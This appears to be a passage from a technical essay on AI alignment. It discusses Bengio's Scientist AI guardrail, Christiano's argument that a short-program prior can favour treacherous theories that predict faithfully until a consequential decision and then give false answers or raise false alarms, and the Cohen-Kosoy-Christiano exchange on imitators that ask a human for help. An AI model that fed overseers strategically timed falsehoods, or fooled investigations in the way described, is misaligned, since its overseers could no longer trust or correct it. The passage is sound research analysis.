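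Scientist AI has no separate reporter, so anyone can ask it directly about the sentence "The pipe burst". Bengio and colleagues rely on their argument that giving a sentence an odd meaning makes the data harder to explain. For example, a network that took "The pipe burst" to mean "the log shows a burst" would mispredict the repair bill after every sensor failure.

The engineers can therefore include past cases where a sensor failed and somebody later found out. Those records distinguish O from R, but they don't distinguish O from a third theory, in which harm means whatever an investigation would eventually find, and a capable agent might be able to fool an investigation.

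Penalising inconsistent probabilities during training should catch sloppy rationalisations. But a competent person's beliefs about the vault are coherent, so a network that reported those beliefs could pass every consistency test. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is "not fully resolved". They fall back on the argument that a few sentences with shifted meanings do little damage. Only shifts that all help the same harmful plan are dangerous, and they expect those to be rare.

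### A short theory with a strategist inside it

So far the misleading theories have been wrong by accident. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that a prior favouring short programs might give a lot of weight to theories that are wrong on purpose. His argument concerns Solomonoff's universal prior, which covers every possible program, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A short program can describe an entire universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings may evolve in it.
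2. Some of those beings may work out that people elsewhere make important decisions by using a prior over short programs, and may want to influence them.
3. They can write predictions somewhere in their universe that is easy to point to. "Run this universe and read the output at that place" is then itself a short program, and so a theory on the list.
4. An honest theory has to describe our laws of physics and also specify which stream of data, out of everything in our universe, the system is seeing. That second part can take many bits. The strategists can save some of them by concentrating on the data streams that feed into important decisions.
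5. Their theory may therefore be shorter than the honest one. It predicts our data correctly for as long as that serves their purpose, and gives a false answer when a decision matters enough.

A theory 20 bits shorter than the honest one starts with about a million times its weight, and since both fit the data equally well, it keeps that advantage until the betrayal. Computing the posterior more accurately wouldn't help, because the hostile agent succeeds through the combination of prior and objective that people chose. Even a system that optimises the objective perfectly has the problem. Abram Demski makes this point about a broader class of cases in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021).

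The argument has many speculative steps, and nobody has observed anything like what it describes. Its conclusion depends on comparing two description lengths that no one can calculate. Some researchers accept the argument about the prior but not the conclusions others draw from it. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, for example, rejects the inference that an AI system trained purely to predict must be misaligned when it performs optimally. One way to avoid that inference is to define the best predictor by how it performs in the world it is actually in, and to treat the question of whether it is in a simulation as settled. This defines the goal better, but an engineer would still need a prior that achieves it.

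The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues answers a related worry, though it doesn't discuss Christiano's argument by name. They argue that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being malicious itself, just as a detective can think about murderers without being one. If such an explanation came to dominate, people could find it by asking the system to explain its data. The explanation would also make the guardrail stricter, because a theory that includes a malicious agent predicts the harm that agent will do.

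The last reply works for a saboteur inside the plant, but not for Christiano's strategists, who choose what their theory predicts. When the guardrail checks the risk of the burst pipe, their theory gives a probability of 0.001, and nothing in it describes any harm to our plant. The worst-plausible rule does better here than averaging, because a falsely reassuring theory can't lower the maximum, so the honest theory only has to stay on the list. But if it has $2^{-100}$ of the strategists' weight, the cut-off would have to be below about $10^{-30}$ to keep it. The strategists could also block anything they wanted to stop by raising false alarms.

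### The 2021 exchange about asking for help

Cohen thought an AI could limit the damage from a misleading explanation by asking for help. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* introduced his work with Hutter and Nanda on an imitator that consults a human whenever its plausible models of that human disagree. If one of the models is secretly pursuing a goal, it can do harm only by disagreeing with the others, which prompts the imitator to ask the human. Christiano and Kosoy then scrutinized the idea in the comments.

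Christiano's first question was how often the imitator would have to ask the human what to do. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses about the human, only one of which is right, and 1,000 decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all 999 wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, 998 wrong hypotheses agree with the right one and one differs. The split is 999 to 1 every time, so the imitator has to ask about all 1,000 decisions. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to one over the prior probability of the right hypothesis, which Christiano guessed was below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a full model of a human being.

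Cohen conceded that his own bound was worse, but he found the example unrealistic. If the first observation were a paragraph of ordinary text, it would rule out at least half of the hypotheses that started with more weight than the truth, because they would have predicted something else. As long as each observation eliminates half of them, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of one over the truth's prior, which is the length of the true theory in bits. Once the merely mistaken hypotheses are gone, what matters is the truth's weight relative to that of the remaining treacherous hypotheses.

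Kosoy turned this into an algorithm for the simple case in which every prediction is a definite 0 or 1. Let $\delta$ be a known lower limit on the prior of the true hypothesis, and $\epsilon$ an upper limit on the total prior of all the hostile ones. Add up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and those that predict 1. If one total exceeds the other by more than $\epsilon$, the hostile hypotheses can't have changed the result, so the system gives that answer. If only one answer has any support, it gives that one. Otherwise it asks the human. At first, each question removes about half of the surviving weight. Later, each one removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least $\delta$. The total number of questions is therefore roughly

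$$\log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \frac{\epsilon}{\delta}$$

If $\epsilon$ is a millionth and $\delta$ a billionth, that is about a thousand questions, which a human could answer. Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for definite predictions. For uncertain ones, he expected something like $(\epsilon/\delta)^2$ questions, because a hostile hypothesis can shift the probabilities slightly each time. Cohen was less sure that the result would carry over, since small probabilities of error can add up without limit.

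The number of questions then depends on $\epsilon/\delta$. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that this ratio is $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$ questions) or more. He was also concerned that running enough hypotheses to notice disagreement could take a great deal of compute, because efficient learning methods probably run only one most of the time. He added that waiting for a human may not be safe if every well-behaved system stops to ask at the same moment.

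Kosoy proposed changing the prior so that the laws of physics would still need a short description, but the link from physics to the system's own data would only have to be easy to compute. The strategists would then gain little from a shorter link. Christiano worried that a hand-built prior would always leave some gap for an attacker to exploit. He preferred to aim for a system that notices whatever the attacker has noticed, so if strategists can improve on our prior by considering which decisions are important, our system should do the same. Kosoy replied that not every gap is useful to an attacker, because beings who evolved in a universe that fits a biased prior would probably share the bias. She was optimistic about the philosophy, but said she was nowhere near a solution.

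The exchange reduced a strange story to a question about one ratio, which is progress, but engineers still have no way to estimate that ratio. Kosoy's algorithm also needs $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ as inputs, and nothing warns an engineer who sets $\epsilon$ too low.

### Objections to Scientist AI

Critics on AI-safety forums have mostly raised more practical objections to Bengio's plan. One critic argues that a system can't learn what causes what by reading, because no amount of data identifies the right causal model without actions or causal assumptions. The critic adds that AI systems make such discoveries through reinforcement learning, which Bengio wants to avoid. Another commenter replied that the assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally precede their effects and people are usually right when they say that one thing causes another. The critic answered that a system relying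 on people's causal claims would only be indexing human knowledge, and that knowing causes precede effects doesn't help much.

The critic is right that the plant logs will never separate T1 from T2. But records of a randomised trial on the rig do separate them, even if the system reading the records didn't run the trial, and the 2026 design accepts such records as factual observations. The interventions therefore don't have to come from reinforcement learning.

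A related commercial objection is that a laboratory that forbids its AI from deliberately seeking out information will fall behind those that don't, because doing so is often the best way to do science. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that the surrounding software may search, query databases and run code, as long as the Predictor itself gets no reward for what happens in the world. A learned component may even choose which tools to use, provided that its only measure of success is improvement in the training objective. The system therefore need not be passive, but whether it would be as quick as an agent trained on results has yet to be tested. The paper leaves the design of such systems to later work.

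The same critic points to decades of attempts and doubts that anyone can construct a formal language that maps onto reality. The critic adds that training on human text instead brings back the risk of a model that plays a malicious character. The 2026 design uses ordinary language and relies on contextualization to keep the Predictor from speaking as the characters it explains. The objection stands until somebody builds and tests that step.

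Other critics accept that the system might have no goals but worry about the people using it. One response to Bengio's 2023 essay argued that human ethics are already inadequate for the technology people have, and that an AI scientist would widen the gap. Its author would rather develop ethics as a science, hand that over to AI too, and then perhaps let the AI act. A commenter objected that keeping a machine from going wrong and keeping people from misusing it are separate problems, and that a solution to the first is worth having. The commenter's view seems better. Bengio said in the essay that his proposal left the political problem open.

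A last objection is that honest answers can be dangerous. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the system might describe a series of steps that includes building an AI agent to do the research, and the person could follow them without noticing the risk. Scientist AI's guardrail is meant to prevent this by estimating, before the system releases an answer, how much releasing it would raise the probability of harm. But that estimate comes from the same posterior as the answer. If no theory on the list implies that the proposed agent is dangerous, the system will recommend building it and the guardrail will allow the answer.
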